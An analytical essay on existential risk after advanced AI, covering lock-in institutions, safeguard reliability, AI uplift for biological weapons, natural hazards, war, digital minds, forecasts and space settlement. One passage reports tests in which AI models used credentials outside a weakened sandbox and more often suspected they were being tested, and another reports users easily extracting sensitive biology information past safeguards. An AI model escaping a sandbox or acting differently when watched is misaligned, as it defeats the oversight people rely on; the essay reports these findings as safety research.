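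They conclude that such an institution could pursue its goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. This answers Thorstad's doubt that any institution founded today could last so long, but only for institutions that nobody can build yet.

Copying can make the loss of an institution's records very unlikely. Suppose the institution keeps ten copies, each with an independent 1 percent chance of destruction per year, and replaces any that it loses. The chance of losing all ten in the same year is 10^−20, and the chance of this happening at any point in a billion years is about one in a hundred billion. The calculation fails if a single cause, such as a deliberate attack, can destroy every copy. Copying also cannot correct a mistake in the original goals.

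The institution would also need very broad political support. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suppose that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set it up and give it the means to defend itself. Their argument applies to almost any set of goals, so a dictator's institution could last as long as a benevolent one. Forethought also warns that coordination tools could help small cliques gain and keep power.

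The constant-value model makes lock-in look better than it should because it assumes that a locked-in civilisation is worth as much per century as a free one. If lock-in cut n from 0.001 to 0.0001, the expected value of the future would rise about tenfold under this model, which would far outweigh even a 10 percent chance of locking in a worthless regime. But the gain would disappear if a locked-in civilisation were worth only a tenth as much per century as a free one.

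Less extreme institutions could lower risk for a time and then fail. Suppose that safeguards cut the risk per century from R = 1 percent to r = 0.01 percent, but have a chance q each century of collapsing for good, which would return the risk to R. Civilisation would then last about (1 + q/R)/(r + q) centuries on average.

| Chance per century that the safeguards collapse for good | Expected length of the future |
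|---|---|
| No safeguards at all | 100 centuries |
| 10% | 110 centuries |
| 1% | 198 centuries |
| 0.1% | 1,000 centuries |
| 0.01% | 5,050 centuries |
| They never collapse | 10,000 centuries |

These safeguards remove 99 percent of the risk while they work. But if they have a 1 percent chance of collapsing each century, they only double the length of the future. For very long futures, the safeguards' reliability can matter more than how much they reduce the risk.

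The outlook is much better if people can repair the safeguards. If the safeguards still had a 1 percent chance of collapsing each century, civilisation would last about 5,000 centuries if repairs took a century on average, and about 9,100 if they took a decade. Institutions do not need to be indestructible if people notice when they fail and can rebuild them. Lock-in works against this because people cannot replace or repair a locked-in institution if its goals are wrong.

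### Biological weapons as a test case

Engineered pathogens are a useful test case because AI can help both attackers and defenders, and researchers have begun to measure its effects.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners with difficult laboratory work. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. About half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use the leading language models of mid-2025, with the filters that block dangerous answers switched off. Together, the tasks resembled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence, though the trial used a harmless virus. Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76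 without it (6.6 percent).

AI may still have helped. Active Site, which ran the trial, notes in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that so few people finished that one or two lucky participants could swing the result. Hong and colleagues calculate that they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completing the core tasks. They also pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI lowered the success rate, to 2.62. Participants with AI were also ahead on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked.

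Computer-based tests had suggested a larger effect. One of the trial's organisers writes in a post for METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, that OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026) reports that beginners using AI were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners without it. That multiple exaggerates how capable they became, since accuracy was about 5 percent without AI and 17 percent with it, as the blogger thinkingaides points out in *Novice Uplift?*. Nearly 90 percent of the study's participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information out of the models despite the safeguards.

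Part of the gap between computer tests and laboratory results may come from manual skills that are hard to learn from text. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But the models also often gave incorrect advice, according to a later analysis of the participants' conversations by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, reported in Homeland Security Newswire's news roundup *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*. Better models would probably remove that obstacle, so the trial is weak evidence of how much help AI could eventually give.

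More recent models help experts considerably but still have weaknesses. Anthropic had teams of specialists use Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, for demanding research exercises. thezvi quotes the company's results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, up from 8.4 days for an earlier model. Yet no submission has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model was a poor judge of which ideas were new. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached the company's second threshold for biological risk. thezvi agrees but complains that Anthropic has not made clear what result would reach it.

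OpenAI's findings on GPT-6.2 Astra are similar. Two experts in pandemic science tested the model without its usual restrictions and found that it had trouble combining known biological concepts into new threats, according to passages reproduced in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026). OpenAI also commissioned a test of how much of a simulated laboratory project the model could carry out alone, but has not yet decided what score would be worrying.

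These findings are reassuring about 2026 but less so about the period the argument concerns. Poor judgement and a lack of originality would no longer hold advanced AI back. The need for materials, equipment and willing participants might still restrain an attacker. In War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, a researcher argues that AI tools already help moderately skilled people alter existing viruses, but cannot invent new ones from nothing or replace vital parts of the supply chain. On this view, the main defence is the ability to stop pandemics of known viruses. The need for supplies should outlast any shortage of expertise, unless equipment becomes so cheap and automated that controlling it is impractical.

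Governments and companies are also using AI for defence. The United Kingdom has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from companies, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The United States has new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, and the start-up Radical Numerics says its model can identify both natural and AI-engineered pathogens. Nobody has yet shown that such projects lower the risk of an existential catastrophe, but they do show that defenders will also have AI, and defenders can usually outspend a terrorist group.

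Because no single safeguard is enough, RAND recommends several layers of protection: restricting access to dangerous AI tools, screening the materials for weapons, detecting misuse, and preparing to deter and respond to attacks. If four layers each stopped nine attempts in ten, and failed independently, only one attempt in 10,000 would get through. With a hundred serious attempts per century, the chance of at least one success would still be about 1 percent. The chance of civilisation ending would be lower, since not every success would end it. But the layers might not fail independently, because an attacker with a better AI system could use it against all of them, and that would make a success more likely.

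Experience so far also suggests that safeguards will sometimes lapse. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes an 11-month gap in the company's protection. The chats involved contractors rather than the public, which limited the exposure. Companies also have commercial and scientific reasons to loosen their safeguards. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company cut the number of biology requests the model blocked by about 85 percent, because it had been refusing too much legitimate work, though the company still barred areas such as virology and toxicology.

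The following month, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026). It described five such cases. In *Anthropic report* (2026), the physician Céline Gounder objects that the company acted voluntarily and that no law would have required it to act. She also identifies gaps in the rules on DNA screening and risky research. Even if several developers had excellent safeguards, an attacker could therefore still use another company's model.

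Biological risk is a plausible example of a risk that would be hard to keep near zero, even though AI could cut it substantially. Keeping it there would take either a lasting technological advantage for defenders or controls that cover nearly everyone and can be restored quickly when they fail. A single country can develop vaccines and detectors, but it can't impose controls worldwide.

### Would AI's own risk fall below the others?

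For a to fall below these other risks and stay there, aligned AI would have to stop any misaligned system built later. *AGI and Lock-In* suggests that a dominant aligned AI system probably could. Rethink Priorities calls such claims speculative, because nobody knows how capable the defending system would need to be or how much freedom people would have to give up.

Computer security gives a rough idea of what the defence might involve. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, has used successive versions of Claude to find flaws in its software. In Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead says that each round has left fewer and subtler flaws, yet Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled its predecessor's discovery figures. Defenders can make lasting progress this way because a repaired flaw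 usually stays repaired, but they need a model about as capable as the attacker's. If a misaligned system became much stronger than the systems guarding against it, earlier successes would offer little protection.

The required level of safety is high if developers keep building new kinds of AI. Suppose that a new generation appears every five years, or twenty per century, and that n, the non-AI risk per century, is 0.001. For a to be a tenth of n, each generation could carry no more than a 1 in 200,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe. A chance of 1 in 10,000 per generation would add up to about 0.2 percent per century, twice the non-AI risk.

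Nobody can currently show that a system is that safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) judges it "very unlikely" that the models it covers have a severe and pervasive misalignment that the company has missed, and only "somewhat likely" that catastrophic harm from such a misalignment would be mitigated. These are verbal judgements about present models, and what the company calls a catastrophe need not be existential. Even so, they are far from evidence for odds of 1 in 200,000.

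Some measures of AI behaviour have improved quickly. Anthropic placed its models in more than 1,800 test scenarios with a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a program from reaching other systems. Most tasks were impossible to solve without escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 percent, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent. But Mythos 5.2 also said more often than earlier Claude models that it suspected it was being tested. Anthropic accepts that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. If systems behave differently when they detect a test, better test results may overstate how much safer they have become.

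Developers do not treat the problem as solved. Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next generation of models from November 2026 to January 2027 to strengthen security and alignment first. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this a precaution and said that no incident had prompted it, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026). Still, *a* may not remain high after advanced AI arrives, since AI may eventually do alignment research much better than people can. Progress might also slow once the main discoveries have been made, which would lower *a* by making new generations rare.

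Even an AI system that started out aligned could drift away from human values. A system's goals might change as it copies or modifies itself, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose that it guard against this by comparing its current goals with a protected record of the originals. That might not prevent value drift as Rethink Priorities defines it, which is a growing difference between the AI's objectives and those of humanity at the time. Human values change too, so a system with stable goals could end up opposing what later generations want. A system that kept adjusting to human values would avoid this, but people or other AI systems could try to manipulate the adjustments.

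Bad actors could also take control of an obedient AI system. Rethink Priorities includes among them terrorists and people who would use AI to take a larger share of the world's wealth without making anyone else better off. It also says that even well-meaning rulers might waste much of humanity's potential, for instance by lacking the ambition to settle space. AI could also make theft and sabotage easier. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can, with the right tools and access, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

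Misuse makes it harder to separate a from n. A dictator's use of obedient AI counts as a non-AI risk, so the argument would still formally hold if the risk of misuse were high. But the practical conclusion would change, because the best ways to reduce that risk might be to secure AI models against theft and limit who can command them. This work usually falls under AI governance and is quite different from work on pandemics or asteroids.

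Unknown risks could increase either number. Advanced AI might make discoveries much faster than people do, and some could lead to weapons that nobody has yet imagined. Rethink Priorities observes that this danger would never end if technological progress had no limit. Even if progress has a limit, civilization may develop dangerous inventions before reaching it. Aligned AI might foresee some of them, but it would have to identify each danger and prepare a defence before anyone caused a catastrophe.

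Another difficulty for the argument is that the conditions that make AI risk (a) very low tend to make non-AI risk (n) low as well. An institution able to prevent anyone from ever building misaligned AI would need to watch computing facilities everywhere and overrule governments. It could probably also find secret weapons laboratories and prevent major wars. Conversely, if governments remain too divided to prevent wars or control pathogens, they may also be too divided to stop one another from deploying unsafe AI.

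It is still possible for a to be low while n is much higher. Dangerous AI might need large data centres that are easy to detect, while a pathogen needs only a small laboratory. Alignment might also become routine engineering, so that each government could control its own AI systems without trusting the others. The main danger could then be conflict between governments with obedient and very powerful AI, rather than AI that disobeys. This would last only if competition did not push governments to deploy systems before testing them properly. They might prevent that with a treaty limited to AI safety, much as rival nuclear powers have agreed to ban certain tests while keeping their weapons.

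## Which non-AI risks could remain?

The non-AI risks that might remain after advanced AI arrives differ in how well anyone can measure them and in whether they threaten machines as well as people. A civilisation that includes digital minds might survive events that would kill every human.

### Natural hazards

Nature is the best-measured source of risk, even though there are no past human extinctions to count. Adding up the known hazards would leave out the unknown ones, so Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, instead use how long humans have survived to estimate how high the yearly risk from all natural causes could have been. If the risk is a constant μ per year, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt).

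*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly extinction risk had been 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would have been only one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been 10 percent, so a risk above that level is unlikely but can't be ruled out. Longer records give tighter bounds, which the table converts into risk per century.

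| Record of survival | Years | Risk per century at which survival had a 10% chance | Risk per century at which survival had a one in a million chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, from fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 0.12% | 0.69% |
| *Homo sapiens*, from fossils in Morocco | 315,000 | 0.07% | 0.44% |
| Since the split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 0.04% | 0.24% |
| The genus *Homo* | 2,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.07% |

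The two-million-year record of the genus Homo gives the lowest figure, about 1 in 8,700 per century. But several human species died out in that time, so the record shows only that the genus as a whole survived.

A record of survival can mislead, because a species that died out early would not be around to study its past. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues test the size of this effect by assuming that humans had to develop science before they could do the calculation. If science depends on one lucky step, the 1 in 14,000 bound rises only to about 1 in 12,000, however unlikely the step is. The increase is small because, in a very dangerous world, the few species that developed science would have done so quickly and would see only a short history.

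The method fails if science always takes nearly 200,000 years to develop, because every scientific species would then have a long history. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think such a fixed timetable is implausible. Signs of modern behaviour, such as art and advanced tools, appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, but became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. The bounds also fit the fossil record of other species. Mammal species die out at a rate of at most about 1.8 per million years, or roughly 1 in 5,600 per century.

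The known hazards that could most plausibly cause extinction are rarer than that, but smaller asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions may be more frequent. The next table uses the average intervals that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues collected.

| Event | Average interval in years | Chance per century |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid at least 1 km across | 500,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Asteroid at least 5 km across | 6 million | 1 in 60,000 |
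| Supervolcanic eruption | 17,000 to 1.1 million | 1 in 170 to 1 in 11,000 |
| Flood basalt, a vast outpouring of lava | 32 million | 1 in 320,000 |
| Nearby supernova | 100 million | 1 in 1 million |
| Nearby gamma-ray burst | 170 million | 1 in 1.7 million |

The more frequent events would probably not cause extinction. The Toba eruption in Indonesia 74,000 years ago was the largest of the past two million years, but archaeologists have found that communities in South Africa thrived both before and after it. If humanity could survive supervolcanoes and the smaller asteroids but none of the other events, the total risk would be about 1 in 47,000 per century, and humanity would last 4.7 million years on average. Deflecting the large asteroids would extend that to about 21 million years.

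Natural hazards could therefore limit the future only if AI removed nearly all other risks. They are also among the easier dangers for AI to reduce. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) cites an estimate of 1 in 120,000 for the chance that an asteroid over 1 km across will hit the Earth in the coming century. That is far below the long-run average of 1 in 5,000, because astronomers have traced the paths of 95 percent of these asteroids and found none on course to hit the Earth. Later centuries will need new surveys, which AI could make more complete.

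Digital minds would be less exposed than people to most natural hazards. A large impact or eruption would kill mainly by blocking sunlight and ruining harvests, and a gamma-ray burst would kill mainly by stripping away the ozone layer. Machines don't need food, and a data centre with nuclear power could keep running without sunlight, though it would still need spare parts. However, a severe solar storm might harm a civilisation of machines more than a farming society.

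The fossil record has little bearing on such a civilisation, and it doesn't settle the question for people either, because it is evidence about extinction. Small bands of hunters survived for hundreds of thousands of years, but that hardly shows whether an industrial society could recover from a collapse. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins also report the risk researcher Seth Baum's warning that the bound doesn't account for how natural hazards might interact with the fragility of modern civilisation. For example, a government might mistake an asteroid explosion for a nuclear attack and retaliate, in which case most of the danger would come from the weapons.

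### Pathogens and digital minds

A natural pandemic is unlikely to cause extinction by itself. It would have to reach almost every community on Earth and kill or sterilise almost everyone it infected. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins know of no credible account of how that could happen. Disease contributed to only 3.7 percent of known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008.

Engineered pathogens could be worse than natural ones because their makers could combine traits that rarely occur together. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins describe two scenarios from earlier work. In one, a fast-spreading disease stops the supply of food, water and power. In the other, a disease with a long incubation period infects most of humanity before anyone notices it. They also discuss mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses. In 2024 a group of leading biologists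 called for a halt to research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, because they could probably evade natural predators and the immune systems of people, animals and plants.

Williams, who helped to analyse a large forecasting tournament on existential risk, compares estimates of the chance of a biological extinction or similar catastrophe over roughly the next century. They range from about 0.01 percent to Ord's 3.3 percent, a factor of more than 300. AI could raise or lower the risk because it can help both attackers and defenders.

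Pathogens can't infect machines, however. If digital minds could run power stations, make computer chips and repair their own equipment, they could carry on after a pandemic had killed every human. Until they could do this, they would probably fail soon after the people who maintained them died, so a pandemic could still end all intelligent life on Earth.

Whether a pandemic that left such digital minds behind would be an existential catastrophe depends partly on the definition. It would be one if any human extinction counts. But Bostrom's 2013 definition, which Thorstad quotes, refers to the extinction of "Earth-originating intelligent life", which would include digital minds. *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) similarly uses "human civilization" for any civilisation that traces back to the present human population, including one led by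 robots, so human civilisation in this sense could outlive humanity.

How much of the future's value would survive human extinction depends partly on whether digital minds have experiences. If they don't, a world containing only them might be worth nothing, however intelligent they were. If they can live good lives, they might account for most of the value even while people are alive, because computers could support far more digital minds than there are people. Some people may also think that humanity's survival matters in itself, whatever else exists.

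The constant-risk model can be extended to treat people and digital minds separately. Suppose that each century has a 0.09 percent chance of a biological catastrophe that kills all people but no digital minds, and a 0.01 percent chance of another non-AI catastrophe that kills both. If neither group can replace the other, people would last about 1,000 centuries on average and digital minds about 10,000. The value of the future then depends on how much of each century's value comes from digital minds.

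| Digital minds' share of each century's value | Value of the future, in centuries | After eliminating biological risk | After halving non-biological risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,053 |
| 50% | 5,500 | 10,000 | 10,526 |
| 90% | 9,100 | 10,000 | 18,105 |

People who agree on every probability could still disagree about which risk limits the value of the future, depending on how much they value digital minds. If only human lives count, biological risk is nine tenths of the problem, and eliminating it multiplies the value of the future by ten. If digital minds hold 90 percent of the value, eliminating biological risk adds only about 10 percent, while halving the much smaller non-biological risk nearly doubles the total.

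The model leaves out some ways the two groups could affect each other. Digital minds might be able to bring humans back from stored genetic information, in which case human extinction would not be permanent. Digital minds would also be vulnerable themselves, because many copies of the same mind would share the same software flaws, and a computer virus could harm them as a pathogen harms people.

### War and self-replicating machines

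War is more dangerous than disease for a civilisation that includes digital minds, because armies can attack machines deliberately. Data centres, power stations and chip factories would be obvious targets. A nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics over a wide area.

Nuclear war threatens people mainly through nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight for years and causes famine. Scientists disagree about how severe it would be. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite one team's estimate that a war between India and Pakistan could kill over 2 billion people, and a war between Russia and the United States over 5 billion. Another team expects a milder winter because it thinks less soot would reach the upper atmosphere. Even the higher estimate leaves billions of survivors. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins think nuclear war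 is unlikely to cause extinction directly. It could still leave humanity much less able to deal with the next disaster.

Judgements about the chance of war are no firmer. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. Even if only one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, his lower figure would make the risk that year more than four times the highest annual natural risk consistent with how long *Homo sapiens* has survived. *Can humanity achieve century nuclear peace* surveyed 110 specialists and 41 expert forecasters. The specialists' median estimate was a 5 percent chance that nuclear weapons will kill at least 10 million people by 2045. If that rate continued for a century, the chance would be more than one in five, though a catastrophe of that size would be far from an existential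 one.

War is a strong candidate to remain a risk after advanced AI because its causes are political. Better forecasting and AI negotiators might prevent some wars, but governments can also use AI to build weapons. The number of nuclear warheads fell from a peak of more than 70,000 in the 1980s to about 12,500 in 2023, but it could rise again once AI has made manufacturing cheap. New weapons in the next century could also be as far beyond nuclear weapons as nuclear weapons were beyond cannon.

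One possible risk is machines that copy themselves using the materials around them. If a gram of such machines doubled in mass every day, it would weigh about a trillion tonnes after 60 days. Shortages of energy and raw materials would slow this growth, as they do for bacteria, which have been copying themselves for billions of years without consuming the planet. But designed machines might use materials and energy sources that bacteria can't. They could also take apart computers and power lines, so digital minds could be at risk too.

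Nobody has a meaningful estimate of the risk from tiny self-replicating machines, since they don't exist. The early worry was that they would accidentally escape from a factory. Chris Phoenix and the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler argued in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004) that this was largely a misunderstanding, because a factory that built products atom by atom would not need machines that could move about, feed on natural materials or copy themselves. They thought such machines would be very hard to build and that people would have little reason to build them. They were more concerned about an arms race in other weapons that the same technology would make possible. If they are right, the risk from self-replicating machines is mostly part of the risk from war.

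### Inventions not yet imagined

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom offers a way to think about unknown dangers by comparing human creativity to drawing balls from an urn. Each ball is a possible invention. White balls are beneficial, grey ones do both good and harm, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball so far, but Bostrom thinks this has been mostly luck, because people rarely know a ball's colour before they draw it. They also can't put a ball back, because they have no reliable way to forget an invention.

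Bostrom's main example is nuclear weapons, which need rare materials that only a state can readily produce. Physicists did not know this before they studied the problem. Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Even if only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, that would be thousands of people with the means to do it, and no government could stop them all.

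Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably prevent small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, the world can't reliably solve global problems that require cooperation, and people have such varied motives that a few would destroy civilisation if they could. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make anthrax weapons and attacked people with nerve agents, as a real example of people with such motives.

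Bostrom distinguishes four ways in which the world could be vulnerable:

- A weapon becomes so cheap and easy to make that a few malicious people can cause mass destruction.
- A weapon gives powerful states a strong reason to strike first.
- A technology gives very many people a reason to do something slightly harmful, and the harm adds up to a disaster.
- A technology has a hidden danger, and its inventors cause the disaster by accident.

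Before a particle collider in the United States began operating, some people feared that it might create a form of matter that would destroy the Earth. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report published estimates of that risk ranging from 2 in 100 million to 1 in 100,000. It was reassuring that cosmic rays had been causing much more energetic collisions for billions of years without disaster, but this kind of evidence is available only when similar events have already happened in nature.

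The hypothesis is limited evidence of existential risk. Bostrom does not claim to know that it is true. His threshold for devastation is the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a halving of world output that lasts more than a decade, and humanity could recover from either. The protections he proposes, very effective policing and global government, could also create a tyranny that was itself an existential catastrophe. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins note the related criticism that people could use fear of extinction to justify authoritarian rule or pre-emptive war.

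Advanced AI would change the risk from new technologies mainly by speeding up their invention. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI able to do research could produce a century's worth of technological progress in a few years. They expect this to bring new weapons of mass destruction, among other challenges, and to leave people little time to respond to each.

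The value of n depends partly on whether the urn holds a finite number of dangerous technologies. Sittler's example had 500, each with a 1 percent chance of being fatal. If AI invented all of them within a decade, most of the danger would come during the arrival of AI and would lower p, the chance of getting through it. Later centuries would face no new fatal inventions, so n could be low. But some inventions would stay dangerous for as long as people could use them. A bomb that anyone can make is a state risk, and n would remain high until someone found a defence or a way to control its users. If the number of dangerous technologies is unlimited, new ones would keep n high even then.

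### Forecasts by source

The most systematic forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 and published in 2023. In it, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events a year or two ahead, forecast the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of humanity within a five-year period. They also forecast the chance of extinction, which the institute defined as the population falling below 5,000. The table gives median forecasts for the period to 2100. The overall figures come from the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the nuclear experts' forecast from its *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*, and the rest from posts by Williams and by Hadshar.

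| Source | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, experts in the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Pathogens, natural and engineered | 1.8% | 0.012% | 1.01% |
| All sources | 9% | 1% | 6% |

Superforecasters put the extinction risk from other natural hazards at 0.0043 percent. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* notes that this figure excludes natural pathogens. The superforecasters' forecasts for the non-AI sources add up to about 0.09 percent, while the experts' two figures add up to about 1.6 percent. The superforecasters' total is close to the 0.1 percent per century in many of the examples above, but this is not evidence that 0.1 percent is right for the world after AI.

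The two groups also ranked the risks differently. Superforecasters considered extinction from nuclear weapons six times as likely as extinction from pathogens. The experts' median estimate was higher for pathogens than for nuclear weapons, although Williams writes that every group in the tournament considered biological risk the smallest of the three. Only seven biological experts answered the final survey, so their median could easily have been different. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters disagreed about nuclear risk largely because they disagreed about nuclear winter. Some thought a regional war could cause a catastrophic winter, while others doubted that even a global war would.

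Very small probabilities are hard to estimate. In a separate survey of the public, people gave probabilities of extinction about a million times lower when asked for odds instead of percentages, according to a reader's comment on the institute's announcement. An employee of the institute replied that the size of the effect had surprised the researchers, but thought it would be smaller among experts and superforecasters.

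The Forecasting Research Institute's later update, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, is of little help in choosing between the groups. It covers the 38 of 172 questions whose answers were known by then. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had put the chance of AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3 percent, and experts had put it at 8.6 percent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. But accuracy on these short-range questions had no clear relationship with people's views about existential risk, and the update contains no new forecasts of extinction.

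Like Ord's estimates, all these forecasts concern roughly the present century rather than the world after AI arrives. A follow-up survey came closer to the right period. It asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, which it defined as cheap AI able to replace human labour entirely or to transform the world as profoundly, had arrived by 2070, and then to estimate the chance of human extinction. Hadshar reports the medians:

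| Group | Extinction by 2100 | Extinction by 2200 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 3% |
| AI experts | 6% | 7% |

The AI experts' answers put most of the danger before 2100 and little more in the following century, as a transition risk would. The superforecasters expected more of the danger to come later. Both groups' answers imply a risk of roughly 1 or 2 percent between 2100 and 2200, well above 0.1 percent. Hadshar labels these figures as AI risk, but the question did not specify a cause, so they might include wars and pandemics. The difference between two medians is also only a rough guide to what anyone believed.

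### What counts as a non-AI risk?

A weapon that AI designs and people use could count as either an AI risk or a non-AI risk. Under a narrow definition, a risk is an AI risk only if an AI system is pursuing its own aims. A pathogen that a terrorist releases is then a non-AI risk, even if an AI system designed all of it, but the same pathogen is an AI risk if a misaligned system releases it. Many writers use other definitions. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins list three ways AI could lead to catastrophe: people use it in war, it speeds up dangerous science, or people lose control of it. Only the last is an AI risk under the narrow definition.

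Forecasts often mix AI and non-AI risks. Hadshar reports that tournament participants listed bioweapons, nuclear weapons and tiny robots among the ways AI might cause extinction. Williams suggests that experts may have included pathogens released by an AI system in their estimates of biological risk. Some people might therefore have counted the same event as both kinds of risk, and others as neither.

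The choice of rule can reverse the ranking of the risks. The figures below are invented, and the right-hand columns show the same four risks under two different rules.

| Danger | Risk per century | Who acts? | Was AI needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI, with any weapon | 0.02% | AI | AI |
| People using weapons that AI invented | 0.05% | Non-AI | AI |
| People using weapons that already existed | 0.02% | Non-AI | Non-AI |
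| Natural hazards | 0.001% | Non-AI | Non-AI |
| Total non-AI risk | | 0.071% | 0.021% |
| Total AI risk | | 0.02% | 0.07% |

Under the rule that classifies risks by who acts, the non-AI risks are more than three times as large as the risk from AI, so the argument's fourth premise holds. Under the rule that classifies them by whether AI was needed, AI is the larger risk, so the premise fails. The choice of rule doesn't change the total risk, which is 0.091 percent per century, or the expected value of the future.

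This choice will matter a great deal if MacAskill and Moorhouse are right about the pace of research. AI systems would invent most of the new weapons, so the broader rule would count almost everything except natural hazards and today's arsenals as AI risk. Rethink Priorities considers one such case, in which aligned AI raises existential risk by spurring other dangerous technologies, such as bioengineering.

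However, the broader rule is hard to apply over long periods. People might eventually have invented the same weapons without AI, perhaps a century or two later. AI would then only have sped up their invention, a minor difference in a history lasting thousands of centuries. The narrower rule avoids this problem and keeps the alignment of AI systems separate from the conduct of the people who command them. But it classifies as "non-AI risk" many dangers that governments could reduce only by controlling what AI systems help people build.

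## Would settling space lower the remaining risk?

Many of the hazards that could remain after advanced AI arrives threaten only one planet. Spreading into space could therefore lower n, the non-AI risk per century, because a civilisation with settlements elsewhere could survive the loss of Earth. But each new settlement is also another place where somebody could start a disaster, and a few possible disasters would spread beyond the place where they began.

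### Safety in numbers

If each settlement has an independent chance q of suffering a fatal disaster in a given century, the chance that all N settlements fail in the same century is q^N. If q is 10 percent, a civilisation on one planet faces a 10 percent risk per century. On two planets the risk is 1 percent, and on six it is one in a million. The risk stays at these levels only if survivors resettle any lost planet before the next century begins.

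Even very slow growth in the number of settlements can provide a great deal of protection. Ord observes that logarithmic growth is enough to give a civilisation some chance of surviving such risks forever. For example, suppose q is 10 percent and the civilisation adds a settlement each time its age doubles, so that it has one in the first century, two in the second, three by the fourth and four by the eighth. Its chance of never losing them all is about 88 percent.

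Natural hazards fit this model best. If each of two planets has a 1 in 47,000 chance per century of a natural extinction event, the chance of losing both in the same century is about 1 in 2 billion. The two planets would need to orbit different stars, since a nearby supernova could harm every settlement in the Solar System at once. Settlers around other stars would also be unaffected when the brightening Sun eventually makes Earth uninhabitable.

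The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that every civilisation must become spacefaring to survive. Thorstad doubts that settling space would end the time of perils, because it mainly removes natural risks, which are already small. On Ord's 2020 estimates, eliminating every natural hazard would remove about 0.06 percent of the total risk for the coming century. Natural risks could make up a larger share after AI arrives, if AI lowers the other risks. But even if n fell to 0.001 per century, a natural risk of 1 in 47,000 would be only about 2 percent of it.

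Spaceflight could also add to the danger. Thorstad points out that technology for deflecting asteroids would probably have military and mining uses, which could be more likely to send an asteroid towards the Earth than away from it.

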